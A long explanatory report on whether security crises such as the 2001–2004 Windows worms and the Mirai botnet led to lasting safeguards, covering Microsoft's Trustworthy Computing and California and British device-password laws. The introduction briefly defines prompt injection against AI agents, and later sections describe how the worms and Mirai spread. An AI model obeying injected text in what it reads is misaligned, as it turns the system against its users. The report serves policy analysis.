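# Do consumer technology security crises produce lasting safeguards?

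## How a crisis could lead to a safeguard, and how to tell whether it lasted

A security crisis is an attack, or a public demonstration of one, that draws wide attention to a weakness in products people already own. Consumer technology has had many. Between 2001 and 2004, a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, spread through Windows computers. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it. In 2016, malware named Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, which its operators used to knock websites offline. Router makers have repeatedly shipped devices with passwords that anyone can look up, and waves of browser extensions (add-on programs for browsers such as Chrome) have turned out to be malicious.

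People tend to expect new rules and better products after a security crisis. This is reasonable, because a crisis shows the public a weakness that only specialists knew about, embarrasses the maker and gives politicians a reason to act. But there are also good reasons to doubt it. News coverage ends after a few weeks, long before a law can pass. The insecure devices stay in people's homes, and the maker still has much the same reasons to cut corners. The question is how often a crisis produces a lasting safeguard, meaning a rule, standard, product default or institution that still constrains makers about five years later.

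The same question now matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf using tools, accounts or files. They have their own security weaknesses, notably prompt injection, in which someone places text where the system will read it and the system treats the text as instructions. Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a limited AI incident that could prompt action before a much worse one. The results of earlier crises are some evidence of how much a warning shot might achieve.

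### Why the market does not fix the problem by itself

Many cheap devices leave the factory with a default password set by the maker. This is dangerous when the password is publicly known and identical on many units, because an attacker can use it to log in to any of them. Malware such as Mirai tries these passwords on devices across the internet. It adds the devices it breaks into to a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that one operator controls. The operator can then launch a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which the devices flood a service with traffic until it stops working.

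A maker could prevent much of this cheaply. Makers often don't, partly because buyers cannot see how secure a product is. *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an impact assessment by DCMS, the British ministry then in charge of digital policy, collects figures on the problem. About half of consumers said that security features mattered when they bought a smart device. Of those who did not rank security among their top four considerations, 72 percent said they expected it to be built in already. Only one in five checked their devices for default passwords. Even careful shoppers would have had little to compare. The consumer group Which? examined 253 connected products between October 2019 and January 2021 and found that only four had clear information on how long security updates would continue. Buyers who cannot compare products on security compare them on price,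 so a maker gets no return on the money it spends on security.

The other reason is that much of the damage falls on people other than the product's buyer and seller, which economists call an externality. According to the European think tank interface, botnet operators target websites, company servers and internet infrastructure rather than device owners, so neither the maker nor the owner pays for that damage. The best-documented costs come from a September 2016 attack in which Mirai devices knocked the journalist Brian Krebs's site offline for nearly four days (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). The attacker had paid a few hundred dollars to use 24,000 hijacked devices. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, estimated that continuing to defend it against the attack would have cost millions. Researchers at Berkeley estimated the cost to the devices' owners at about $13.50 each, nearly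 all of it for bandwidth. Krebs thought that estimate was too high, since most owners would never have seen an extra charge on a bill.

An invented example with numbers of that order shows how the incentives work. A company makes 100,000 cameras to sell at $30 each. Giving each camera its own password and printing it on a label would cost another $1 per camera, so the company doesn't do it. Attackers hijack 24,000 of the cameras and use them in a single attack that costs its target $2 million. Each owner of a hijacked camera loses 50 cents in electricity and bandwidth. Separate passwords would have kept the attackers out.

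| Who | Total gain or loss | Per camera sold |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | +$100,000 | +$1.00 |
| Buyers | −$12,000 | −$0.12 |
| Target of the attack | −$2,000,000 | −$20.00 |

Saving a dollar has cost other people about twenty dollars. Yet even a buyer who knew this would not pay an extra dollar to avoid an expected loss of twelve cents. With the Berkeley figure, the expected loss would be $3.24 and an informed buyer would pay, so a clear label on the box might be enough. On Krebs's view of the costs, a label would not be enough, because the twenty-dollar loss falls on people other than the buyer.

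Competition makes this worse. A rival that spends the dollar has to sell a $31 camera next to a $30 one that looks the same. Delay is also risky. *An Exploration of Strict Products Liability and the Internet of Things* (2018), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, describes markets in which the first firm to attract users may end up with nearly all of them. Appeals to conscience have had little effect on these incentives. Britain published a voluntary code of practice for connected devices in 2018, and by 2021, according to DCMS, three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow it.

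A crisis does not change makers' financial incentives. It may briefly frighten buyers and hurt one brand, but once attention moves on, makers can still save a dollar by leaving out the safeguard. Lasting change requires changing those incentives, for instance with a rule that makes every maker spend the dollar, so that none gains by skipping it.

### Three accounts of what follows a crisis

Anthony Downs introduced the issue-attention cycle, a rather discouraging account of how public interest in a problem rises and fades, in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972). *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists its five stages: a pre-problem state, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a realisation of what significant progress would cost, a gradual decline of public interest, and a post-problem state. Downs thought the cycle was most likely where a problem hurts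 only a minority, comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and does not stay exciting. Insecure cameras fit these conditions closely, because few owners notice that anything is wrong, buyers like low prices, and a second botnet attracts less interest than the first.

On this account, public pressure for a safeguard is strongest early, before people have considered what it would require. Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs was vague about whether the public loses interest before or after the government acts. The timing matters because a programme or agency that already exists will not dissolve itself when interest falls, whereas nothing remains if the government has not yet acted. Downs did expect some programmes and agencies to survive, and Peters and Hogwood looked for evidence of this by recording 2,071 foundings, closures and replacements of US federal organisations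 between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the areas where they could compare the years on either side of it, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before. This is decent evidence that governments do not simply drop an issue, but much weaker evidence that anyone's conduct changed, since, as Peters and Hogwood concede, a government can reorganise its offices without changing its policies.

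The political scientist John Kingdon asked why some problems lead to a law while others get only attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three largely separate streams: problems that get noticed, proposals that specialists work on for years, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and the motives of those in office. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Attention often moves on before anyone can work out options from scratch, so the solution may have to exist before the crisis does, and most windows close unused (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Kingdon therefore described people who promote ready-made proposals as "surfers waiting for the big wave" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). A window can also close because the problem seems fixed, one of several causes listed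 in the Commons Library's summary of Kingdon. This is a particular risk in computer security, where a company can publish a patch within days without changing the practice that produced the flaw.

Kingdon was explaining how policies get adopted, not how long they survive, so predictions about durability are inferences from his theory. It seems fair to infer that a crisis should leave little behind if it arrives before anybody has drafted a remedy. It also seems fair to infer that a rule that does pass may last simply because repealing it takes political effort too, and few people will be paying enough attention to try.

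Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, studies focusing events, which the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes as sudden, rare and harmful events that can expose policy failures and open a window. Birkland's main concern is whether anyone learns from them. To learn, in this sense, is to change policy because of a better understanding of what caused the disaster. A government can also merely react, to satisfy the urge to "do something". Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts official responses into five patterns:

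- The government changes policy abruptly, with little attempt to learn. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001.
- Officials publish an obviously incomplete investigation that states the obvious or covers their tracks.
- An investigation takes place and policy changes, but the changes have little to do with the findings.
- A careful investigation leads to no change, because of delay, cost or opposition.
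- A careful investigation leads to changes that follow from it, as when NASA tightened its inspections of heat shields after the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* reported.

Only the last is learning in the full sense, and Birkland thinks it is uncommon. He calls reports of the weaker kinds "fantasy learning documents".

Learning from a crisis does not guarantee that the resulting safeguard will last, however. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes Project Impact, which the US disaster agency FEMA started in 1997 to help towns prepare for floods and earthquakes. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in 2001. The Bush administration ended it that same year. This was easy to do, partly because the project was one FEMA director's initiative and Congress had never required it. On Birkland's account, a remedy works if it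 addresses the real cause, but it survives if it has a legal basis and people who will fight for it, so a hasty statute that misses the cause could easily outlast a programme that addresses it.

### Four kinds of safeguard

If legal footing matters that much, it helps to distinguish between kinds of safeguard. A law binds every maker who sells in a country, including those that have never cared about security, so it removes the advantage of the $30 camera. But laws are slow and need enforcement, and a law about new products does not cover the devices already in use (the installed base). These last a long time. Which? found in 2020 that people expected fridges to last eleven years, while Samsung reported a minimum of two years of security updates for its smart appliances. In a 2019 survey that DCMS cites, owners were more likely to give an old connected device to family or friends, keep it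 at home or sell it than to throw it away.

A technical standard is a document in which engineers and companies agree on what a secure product must do. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes one for consumer devices. Standards include expert detail that legislators cannot supply, but manufacturers can ignore them unless a law or a large customer requires compliance.

A product default is how a product behaves when its owner changes nothing. Examples are automatic updates and a separate password for each unit. Defaults protect the four in five people who never look at the password, which advice has not done. They are especially powerful when set by a platform owner, a company that controls what software may run on a system and can change the system for all users, as Google does for Chrome. A platform owner can add a protection to products already in use within days,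 and can remove it just as fast without legislative approval.

An institution is a body with staff, money and a continuing task, such as a regulator, an accident investigation board or a security team inside a company. It constrains makers only indirectly, but it can notice new problems and has its own reasons to keep attention on the subject. In practice, the different kinds of safeguard depend on one another. A law may cite a standard, the standard may require a default, and an agency may check that products have it.

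### Five tests

Five tests distinguish what a safeguard does in practice from what it is on paper. News reports usually treat the passage of a law as the final outcome.

The first test is whether someone with power over technology makers adopted the safeguard. Evidence of adoption is a statute in force, a published standard, a changed setting in shipped products, or a body with a budget. Announcements and bills that died in committee do not count.

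Enforcement depends on whether anyone checks for compliance and whether breaking the rule brings a penalty, such as a fine, a recall, a sales ban or removal from an app store. A lack of penalties could mean that everyone obeys or that the regulator never checks, so the number of inspections matters more than the number of fines. When the safeguard is a default setting, the software may enforce it, for instance by keeping a device offline until the owner sets a password.

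Compliance means that the products people can buy do what the safeguard requires. Independent tests of those products are the best evidence, and the maker's own paperwork is poor evidence. Which? found default passwords in 9.9 percent of the 253 products it tested. Other researchers, using the manuals of 270 devices, could confirm default passwords in only 4.7 percent and could not tell either way for 48 percent. Organizations can also meet a requirement on paper without acting on it. Birkland describes how American states had to write disaster mitigation plans to qualify for federal money, but then often paid for projects that bore little resemblance to the plans.

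The effect on harm is the hardest of the five to establish, because attackers adapt, old devices stay in use, and the number of attacks changes for reasons unrelated to any rule. Measuring it requires counts of infections, attacks or losses before and after the safeguard, and ideally a comparison with products or countries that the safeguard did not cover. Forecasts are no substitute for this evidence. DCMS estimated the net benefit of a compulsory security baseline at £6.8 billion over ten years, within a range of £0.4 billion to £16.4 billion, but the central figure was based on an assumption that the baseline would halve the number of cyber crime incidents.

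The last test is persistence, meaning whether the safeguard still constrains makers about five years after the crisis. Five years is a convention, chosen because by then news coverage has faded and many of the original sponsors have changed jobs. According to Peters and Hogwood, a government may maintain one of its bodies, terminate it, or replace it with a successor that has a similar task. A safeguard persists if a successor does the same work, but not if the original office survives without doing it. Some rules come so late that they are still new at the five-year mark, so they are in force but it is too early to know whether they will last once attention fades.

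### Two problems of inference

Even a safeguard that passes all five tests may owe little to the crisis before it. In Kingdon's theory, the proposals that get through a window are the ones that already existed, and Birkland adds that people use disasters to press for goals they held beforehand. One check is whether a draft was already moving through a legislature when the attack came. If so, the crisis probably changed the timing more than the content, though timing can matter a great deal if the alternative was another five years of insecure products. A better check is to look at a comparable country or company that had no crisis of its own. If it adopted the same safeguard at about the same time, the crisis was probably not the cause.

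The other problem is that the record leaves out forgotten crises. Not every harmful event becomes a focusing event, and those that led to a law are easier to remember because people keep discussing them in connection with the law. Suppose twenty crises occurred and five produced a lasting safeguard. If people remember those five and three spectacular ones that did not, the success rate looks like five in eight, or 63 percent, when it is really 25 percent. Some errors may instead make the rate look too low, since people can forget a crisis because it was fixed quickly and completely. Nobody has a full list of crises that would correct for these errors. The Windows worms, Mirai and the Jeep hack are all famous, so the share of them that led to a lasting safeguard is a poor estimate of the chance that the next crisis will. They are better evidence of how safeguards come about and what weakens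 them.

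## The Windows worms of 2001 to 2004 and Microsoft's change of course

Much of the malware of the 1990s spread only when someone opened an infected attachment or ran a program from an infected disk. The worst Windows worms of 2001 to 2004 could infect any vulnerable computer that was switched on and connected to the internet, even if its user did nothing.

### How the worms spread

Windows runs many services, which are programs that work in the background. Some of them listen for messages from other machines on a numbered channel called a port. In the early 2000s Windows started several listening services by default, including on home computers whose owners had no use for them, and these accepted messages from any address on the internet. This was safe only if the services handled every possible message correctly. The worms exploited buffer overflows, flaws in which a program copies a message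 into a space too small for it and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can write the message so that the excess contains instructions, which the computer then runs. The infected computer picks more addresses and sends them the same message.

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in this way in July 2001. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours and cited an estimate that the worm and its later strains cost over $2.6 billion. The worm mainly hit home and small-business users, though the press focused on large corporations. Nimda followed in September. It also attacked web servers, but it spread through e-mail, shared folders and infected web pages as well, so its spread depended partly on what users did.

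SQL Slammer, in January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red, which had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that an infected machine could send without waiting, so only the bandwidth of the machine's connection limited its speed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it was sending more than 55 million probes a second within about three minutes. Many network administrators began blocking it within an hour, but it had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted airline flights, cash machines and the data terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle.

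Blaster arrived in August 2003 and used a service included in ordinary desktop versions of Windows. Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003) warned that the worm spread without anyone opening an e-mail or visiting a website.

| Worm | Measured spread | Patch available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | Over 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, doubling every 37 minutes | About one month |
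| SQL Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 computers, over 90 percent of those vulnerable within 10 minutes | About six months |
| Blaster, August 2003 | Over 100,000 computers in the first week, at first doubling about every nine minutes | 26 days |

The counts of Blaster infections are probably too low. Microsoft reported that its removal tool cleaned the worm from 8 million computers in January 2004 alone, and researchers could not fully explain the gap between that figure and the counts.

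All three worms exploited flaws that already had patches, but too few people had installed them. A firewall can protect a machine even if its owner has never heard of the flaw, because it discards unsolicited messages before they reach a listening service. Windows XP had included one since 2001, but it was off by default. After Blaster, CERT/CC (2003), an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, advised people to leave it on unless it broke something. That exception helps explain the default, since a firewall can interfere with file sharing and other programs that expect incoming connections. Millions of computers therefore already had the remedy, but someone had to decide that it was worth the inconvenience.

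### From a memo to a default

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, announced the change of course in an e-mail to all full-time staff on 15 January 2002. He called it Trustworthy Computing and made it the company's highest priority. He wrote that where new features competed with security, "we need to choose security". He also wanted customers to receive fixes automatically. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the full text under a mocking introduction. Gates had cited a safer version of the Outlook e-mail program as an example of good practice, and the introduction pointed out that Microsoft had produced it only after years of public humiliation.

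The worms made the effort more urgent, but people inside the company had begun it earlier. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls explaining security flaws to Gates at a two-hour meeting in December 2001 and giving him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a manual he had co-written. Craig Mundie, a senior executive, was already working on the principles that went into the memo. This fits Kingdon's account quite well, with a company in place of a legislature. Specialists had a proposal ready, and the worms of 2001 helped win it the backing of Gates, the most powerful person at Microsoft.

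Outsiders had reason to withhold judgment. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, noted that Trustworthy Computing was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, though he thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the company's top leadership. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging Microsoft by what it shipped. The first costly sign of Microsoft's commitment came quickly. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the *New York Times*, 7,000 programmers were to stop development in February 2002 for security training. The Windows division also reviewed its existing code for flaws.

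A year later the results looked poor. On 23 January 2003 Gates e-mailed customers about the company's progress. *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* (Singer, 2003) reported a promise that new products would protect more actively. Slammer struck two days after the e-mail. It exploited a database product from 2000, so the review of Windows could hardly have prevented it. Blaster was more embarrassing because the flaw it used was also in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows released after the review.

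Two changes in 2004 were more durable. The Security Development Lifecycle turned the one-off review into a required routine. Product teams had to work out in advance how someone might attack a product, run tools that search code for dangerous patterns, and pass a final security review before release. In August, Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update that turned on an improved firewall by default and pressed owners to switch on automatic updates during installation. Microsoft had produced a memo after one crisis, but it changed the default only after several, three years after Code Red and a year after Blaster.

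### Why Microsoft acted without a law

No government ordered Microsoft to make these changes. Microsoft alone controlled Windows and could change the settings on computers people had bought years before, as Google can now do with Chrome extensions. It also had no competitor selling a nearly identical system at a slightly lower price without the security work.

Much of the cost of the worms also fell on people and organisations that had paid for Windows, whereas the harm from hijacked cameras falls more on outsiders. In one survey, 19 research universities had each spent an average of about $300,000 over five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants.

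These customers could not easily abandon Windows, but they could decline to buy Microsoft's next products, which gave the company a commercial reason to spend money on security. Gates dwelt on this worry in his memo, much of which concerns .NET, the company's new platform for online services. He thought people would not be willing or able to use .NET unless they trusted it, and gave the example of corporations that were slow to move their business online because existing systems were not good enough.

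### Whether harm fell

Some of the best evidence comes from the malware removal tool that Microsoft distributes with its monthly updates. Naraine (2005), in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, reported an analysis by Microsoft program manager Matthew Braverman. Machines running the original release of Windows XP accounted for 79 percent of Blaster removals, those with Service Pack 1 for 21 percent, and those with Service Pack 2 for almost none.

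These figures do not isolate the effect of the firewall. Service Pack 2 also contained the patch for Blaster's flaw, so it would have blocked the worm's main route even without the firewall. The shares of removals also depend on how many computers ran each version, so they are not infection rates. Braverman's wider finding is somewhat stronger evidence. For most of the 25 malware families he listed, the bulk of removals came from XP machines with neither service pack, though people who install updates may also be more careful in other ways. The update probably reduced this type of attack greatly, but the data do not show how much of the reduction came from having the firewall on by default.

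Microsoft had also become quicker at dealing with outbreaks. When the Sasser worm appeared in spring 2004, before Service Pack 2, recovery took five days, compared with 38 for Blaster, according to the company's figures in eWeek's *Sasser*.

The older machines remained a problem. In late 2005 the tool was still removing about 500 copies of Blaster a day. Jason Garms, who worked on it, told Naraine that he thought many were reinfections. Reinstalling Windows from the original disc restored the unpatched version, which the worm, still circulating, could infect again.

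In 2008, Conficker showed that these safeguards still left many computers exposed. According to Microsoft's timeline, the company released a patch on 23 October, and the first version of the worm appeared about a month later. It attacked only unpatched systems, with fairly low success rates. A second version, found at the end of December, could also guess weak passwords on shared network folders and copy itself to removable drives, where it tried to trick people into running it. Conficker went on to infect millions of computers. Automatic updates protected the machines that received them, but many businesses delayed patches and some owners never installed them. The second version's new ways of spreading also bypassed much of the firewall's protection, because an office that shares files has to let some traffic through.

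### The defaults lasted and the priority did not

The defaults pass the five-year test. Windows 7, released in 2009, checked whether the owner had a firewall running and warned them if not, according to Microsoft's account on the memo's tenth anniversary. Windows still ships with its firewall on. The default stays in place unless someone decides to change it, and an executive who wanted to remove it would have to argue for exposing customers to attacks that people remembered.

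A company that makes security a priority must still choose it each time it conflicts with cost or convenience, and by 2023 Microsoft had been putting security second. In May and June of that year, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's hosted e-mail service and read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to create proof that a user has logged in, and anyone who holds the key can forge that proof.

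The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traced how this became possible. The Board was a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. After a large outage that year, it stopped replacing such keys by hand but had not finished an automatic system to replace them, so the old key still worked in 2023. A separate error allowed a key meant for consumer accounts to open business and government ones. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a record of mailbox access. Microsoft offered that record only to customers who paid for a premium service, although Gates had wanted products to emphasise security "right out of the box".

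The Board judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", quoted the 2002 memo and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". The Board's comparison of Microsoft with its competitors makes the finding more persuasive. After attacks in 2009 hit Google and more than twenty other companies, Microsoft's large cloud competitors redesigned their login systems to limit what a thief could do with a stolen key, but Microsoft did not do enough of this. It had learned from the worms to close off listening services on personal computers, which did little to protect login keys in a cloud business that barely existed in 2002.

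### A second overhaul, and the end of the Board

Microsoft announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), its April progress report, put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Every employee's performance review now covered security, and 99 percent of staff had completed mandatory training, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) matched the work to a US government security framework so that customers could follow it more easily. By February 2026, Microsoft (2026) also reported more than 50 new ways of detecting attacks on its own systems. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) gave AI a prominent place because attackers were using the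 most advanced models to find and combine flaws faster than they could by hand.

Most of these figures measure effort, and all of them come from the company. They are decent evidence that Microsoft took the criticism seriously, but little evidence of whether its customers are safer. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* objected that the company, which had halted development of its main products in 2002, had not done so this time. The Board had recommended that Microsoft consider putting new features second until security improved substantially. It also wanted the government's cybersecurity agency to check every year which protections the large cloud companies had in place, and to publish the results. Such checks would be much better evidence than progress reports. In any case, the initiative is only three years old, too young for the persistence test.

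The Board began work in 2022, modelled on the body that investigates American transport accidents, and the Microsoft review was its third. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in January 2025 the new administration ended the membership of every advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security, including the Board, which was then investigating the hacking of nine American telecommunications companies. One dismissed member told Axios that the Board had needed a few years to settle how to run an investigation (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member expected any successors to start from scratch.

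The Board had much the same weakness as Project Impact, the disaster programme that Birkland studied. President Biden created it by executive order, so a later administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress. Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* reports that a group of senators urged the department to bring it back. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties proposed a new review board for cyber and AI incidents in November 2026, amid a series of technology outages. If Congress passes the bill, the new board will have the statutory basis that the old one lacked.

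## The Mirai botnet and the laws that followed

Unlike Windows computers, the devices that Mirai attacked in 2016 had no single company in control of their software. Dozens of manufacturers made them, many of which had no good way to send updates to devices they had sold, and the attacks cost the manufacturers little. Any pressure to change would probably have to come from governments, and several tried to apply it over the next decade.

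### How Mirai took over a device

The Windows worms exploited programming errors. Mirai, in its original form, simply logged in. Many cameras, video recorders and routers left the factory with Telnet switched on, an old service that lets someone type commands into a machine from anywhere on the internet. Anyone who knew the factory user name and password could use it. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), worked out the procedure from the malware's source code:

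1. An infected device sent short probes to random internet addresses to find machines that accepted Telnet connections. Like Slammer, it did not wait for a reply before sending the next probe. It skipped a fixed list of addresses, some of them belonging to the US Department of Defense.
2. When a machine answered, the infected device tried ten logins, picked at random from a built-in list.
3. If one worked, the device sent the machine's address and the login to a server that collected them for the operator.
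4. A separate program, the loader, used the login to enter the machine, checked what kind of system it ran and installed a matching version of Mirai.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name, shut down the Telnet service and killed any rival malware, which kept other attackers out.
6. It then scanned for more victims while waiting for orders from a command server. An order specified a target, a type of attack and a duration.

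The list in the released code contained 62 pairs of user names and passwords, with 46 different passwords among them. Some passwords were generic, such as "password", while others were specific to one manufacturer's cameras or recorders. If all 62 pairs were equally likely, an attempt on a device with one matching login would succeed about one time in six. That was enough because hundreds of thousands of machines were scanning, so another attempt would soon follow.

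Mirai existed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. But restarting did not change the password, so another infected machine could log in and reinfect the device. Most owners had no reason to restart a camera that still seemed to work.

### How far it spread

Antonakakis and colleagues measured the botnet by recording every probe that reached a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. They could recognise Mirai because its probes carried the target's own address in a field that normally holds a random number. Before Mirai appeared, they had seen only three machines send anything with this pattern. To estimate the botnet's size, they counted the machines scanning at the start of each hour. A plain count of addresses came to 55.4 million, which would have been badly misleading because home connections change address often.

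The outbreak began on 1 August 2016, when a single machine at an American hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. At first it doubled every 75 minutes, half as fast as Code Red, perhaps because the devices had slow processors and connections and because guessing passwords takes several tries. The botnet held at 200,000 to 300,000 devices through September. It reached 600,000 at the end of November, after a new variant also began to exploit a flaw in home routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* dates the peak to September, when the famous attacks began, but the measurements he published with his co-authors show that it came two months later.

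By the end of February 2017, only about 100,000 infected devices remained. No government had yet passed a law in response, so something else caused the decline. Much of it occurred in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia had 98.5 percent fewer infected devices than in September, and the Vietnamese operator VNPT had 90 percent fewer. The researchers suspected that some operators had intervened, which seems right, since owners acting individually would be unlikely to produce a drop so concentrated in a few networks.

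Most of the infected devices were also far from the victims. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had about 41.5 percent of the infections, whereas half of the targets were in the United States. A law that covers only products sold in California or Britain does not directly affect a camera sold in Bogotá. It can help there only if manufacturers find it easier to sell one secure version everywhere than to keep making an insecure one for other markets.

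### The attacks, the source code and the prosecutions

The large attacks began on 18 September 2016 against OVH, a French cloud company. Three days later the botnet hit Brian Krebs's site with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. The site had suffered 269 such attacks since 2012, and this one was 35 times the average size. Of the attacking addresses that Akamai recorded, the researchers had also seen 96.4 percent scanning for Mirai.

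On 30 September one of Mirai's creators published the source code on a hacking forum, which allowed anyone to run their own botnet. The researchers later collected more than 1,000 samples of the malware and identified 33 separate groups of command servers, some of which attacked one another. Over five months they recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. Many of the targets were game servers, but a Liberian telephone company was attacked most often.

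One of these newer botnets carried out the best-known attack. On 21 October it flooded Dyn, a company that ran part of the system that turns a site's name into the numerical address a browser needs. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites became hard to reach for hours, although nobody had attacked them directly. The attack on Dyn did more than any other to put insecure cameras on the political agenda, but it was probably a side effect of an attempt to disrupt video games. The orders that the researchers intercepted were aimed at servers handling addresses for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet was attacking other gaming companies that day.

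According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, all aged 20 or 21, pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating and running the original botnet. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that Jha and White had founded a company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks. A court in Alaska sentenced all three to probation and community service in 2018, after they had helped the FBI with other cases. The prosecution was a success by most standards, but it came more than a year after Jha had published the code, and other criminals were already using variants.

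Antonakakis and colleagues called a separate password for each device only "a first step", because they expected attackers to move on to software flaws. They also wanted manufacturers to ship devices with unneeded network services turned off and with automatic updates, much as Microsoft had done with Windows in 2004.

### California's password clause

California acted first. State senator Hannah-Beth Jackson's bill, SB-327, nicknamed the "Teddy Bear and Toaster Act", began in 2017 as a privacy bill at least as much as a security one. The version that the legal blog Inside Privacy described would have required manufacturers to provide reasonable security, tell buyers what information a device could collect, and get consent before collecting more than the device needed. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Support for SB-327 Information Privacy* (2017) cited Mirai, but also a talking doll,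 a vibrator maker that had settled a lawsuit over data collection, and ransomware that had locked hotel guests out of their rooms.

Manufacturers and retailers fought this version, according to Keller and Heckman's *California Enacts First IoT Cybersecurity Law*, and Jackson postponed the bill to the following year. In January 2018 Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin introduced a much narrower bill, *Assembly Bill No. 1906* (California Legislature, 2018), which would have created an "Internet of Things Botnet Prevention Act". It had no notice or consent requirements, but it added a rule about passwords. The legislature eventually passed both bills with identical wording that kept the password rule and dropped most of the privacy provisions in Jackson's bill.

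Mirai seems to have influenced this narrower version more than the original. *Assemblymember Irwin Bill to prevent hacking of IoT devices signed into law* (Office of Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, 2018) gave the botnet's attacks as its first examples of the problem. In *Calif. Starts Ball Rolling With Novel Internet Of Things Law*, Grande (2018) called the Dyn attack the most notable in a series of incidents that had prompted the legislation.

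Governor Jerry Brown signed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. It requires a manufacturer to equip each connected device with "a reasonable security feature or features" that suit the device and the information it handles. For a device that people can log in to from outside the local network, the law accepts either of two arrangements as reasonable:

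- Each unit has its own preset password.
- The device makes the user create a new login before using it for the first time.

Irwin's first draft required one of the two arrangements. The final text counts either one as reasonable but requires neither, so calling it a ban on default passwords, as people often do, overstates it. A manufacturer could argue that some other feature was reasonable too. Probably few would take the risk, since either arrangement is cheap and offers what a lawyer quoted by Grande calls "a path to compliance".

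The rest of the law is vague on purpose. Irwin's office argued that detailed technical requirements go out of date quickly and hold back innovation. This is a fair point, but the vagueness means that the password clause is the only part a manufacturer can easily check itself against. The law does not require security updates and sets no fine of its own. Buyers cannot sue under it, so only the state's attorney general and city and county lawyers can enforce it. Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer, told Grande that he doubted the law would make companies do much more than they were already doing.

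A less obvious gap is that the law's definition of a manufacturer excludes companies that only buy finished devices and put their own brand on them. The Center for Democracy & Technology had described the rebranding and resale of cheap foreign-made devices as a main source of the problem. The law still covers the factory that made the device, but an overseas factory is much harder for a California prosecutor to pursue than a local importer.

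A 2022 bill by Irwin proposed another way for manufacturers to comply, which was to carry a security label that met criteria from NIST, the US standards institute, and required an outside test. Appliance makers had sought something similar in 2018 without success. No such label existed yet, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2392* (2022). California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1798.91.04* shows that the label option was nonetheless part of the law by April 2025.

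### Britain's path from a code to a law

The British government started with a voluntary code. Its report *Secure by Design*, published in March 2018, included a draft of the code, explained how Mirai had used common factory logins, and listed the services the botnet had knocked offline. In the foreword, Margot James, the digital minister, named both Mirai and WannaCry, ransomware that had disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The government preferred to let the market solve the problem, but said it would make the guidelines compulsory if that did not happen "and quickly".

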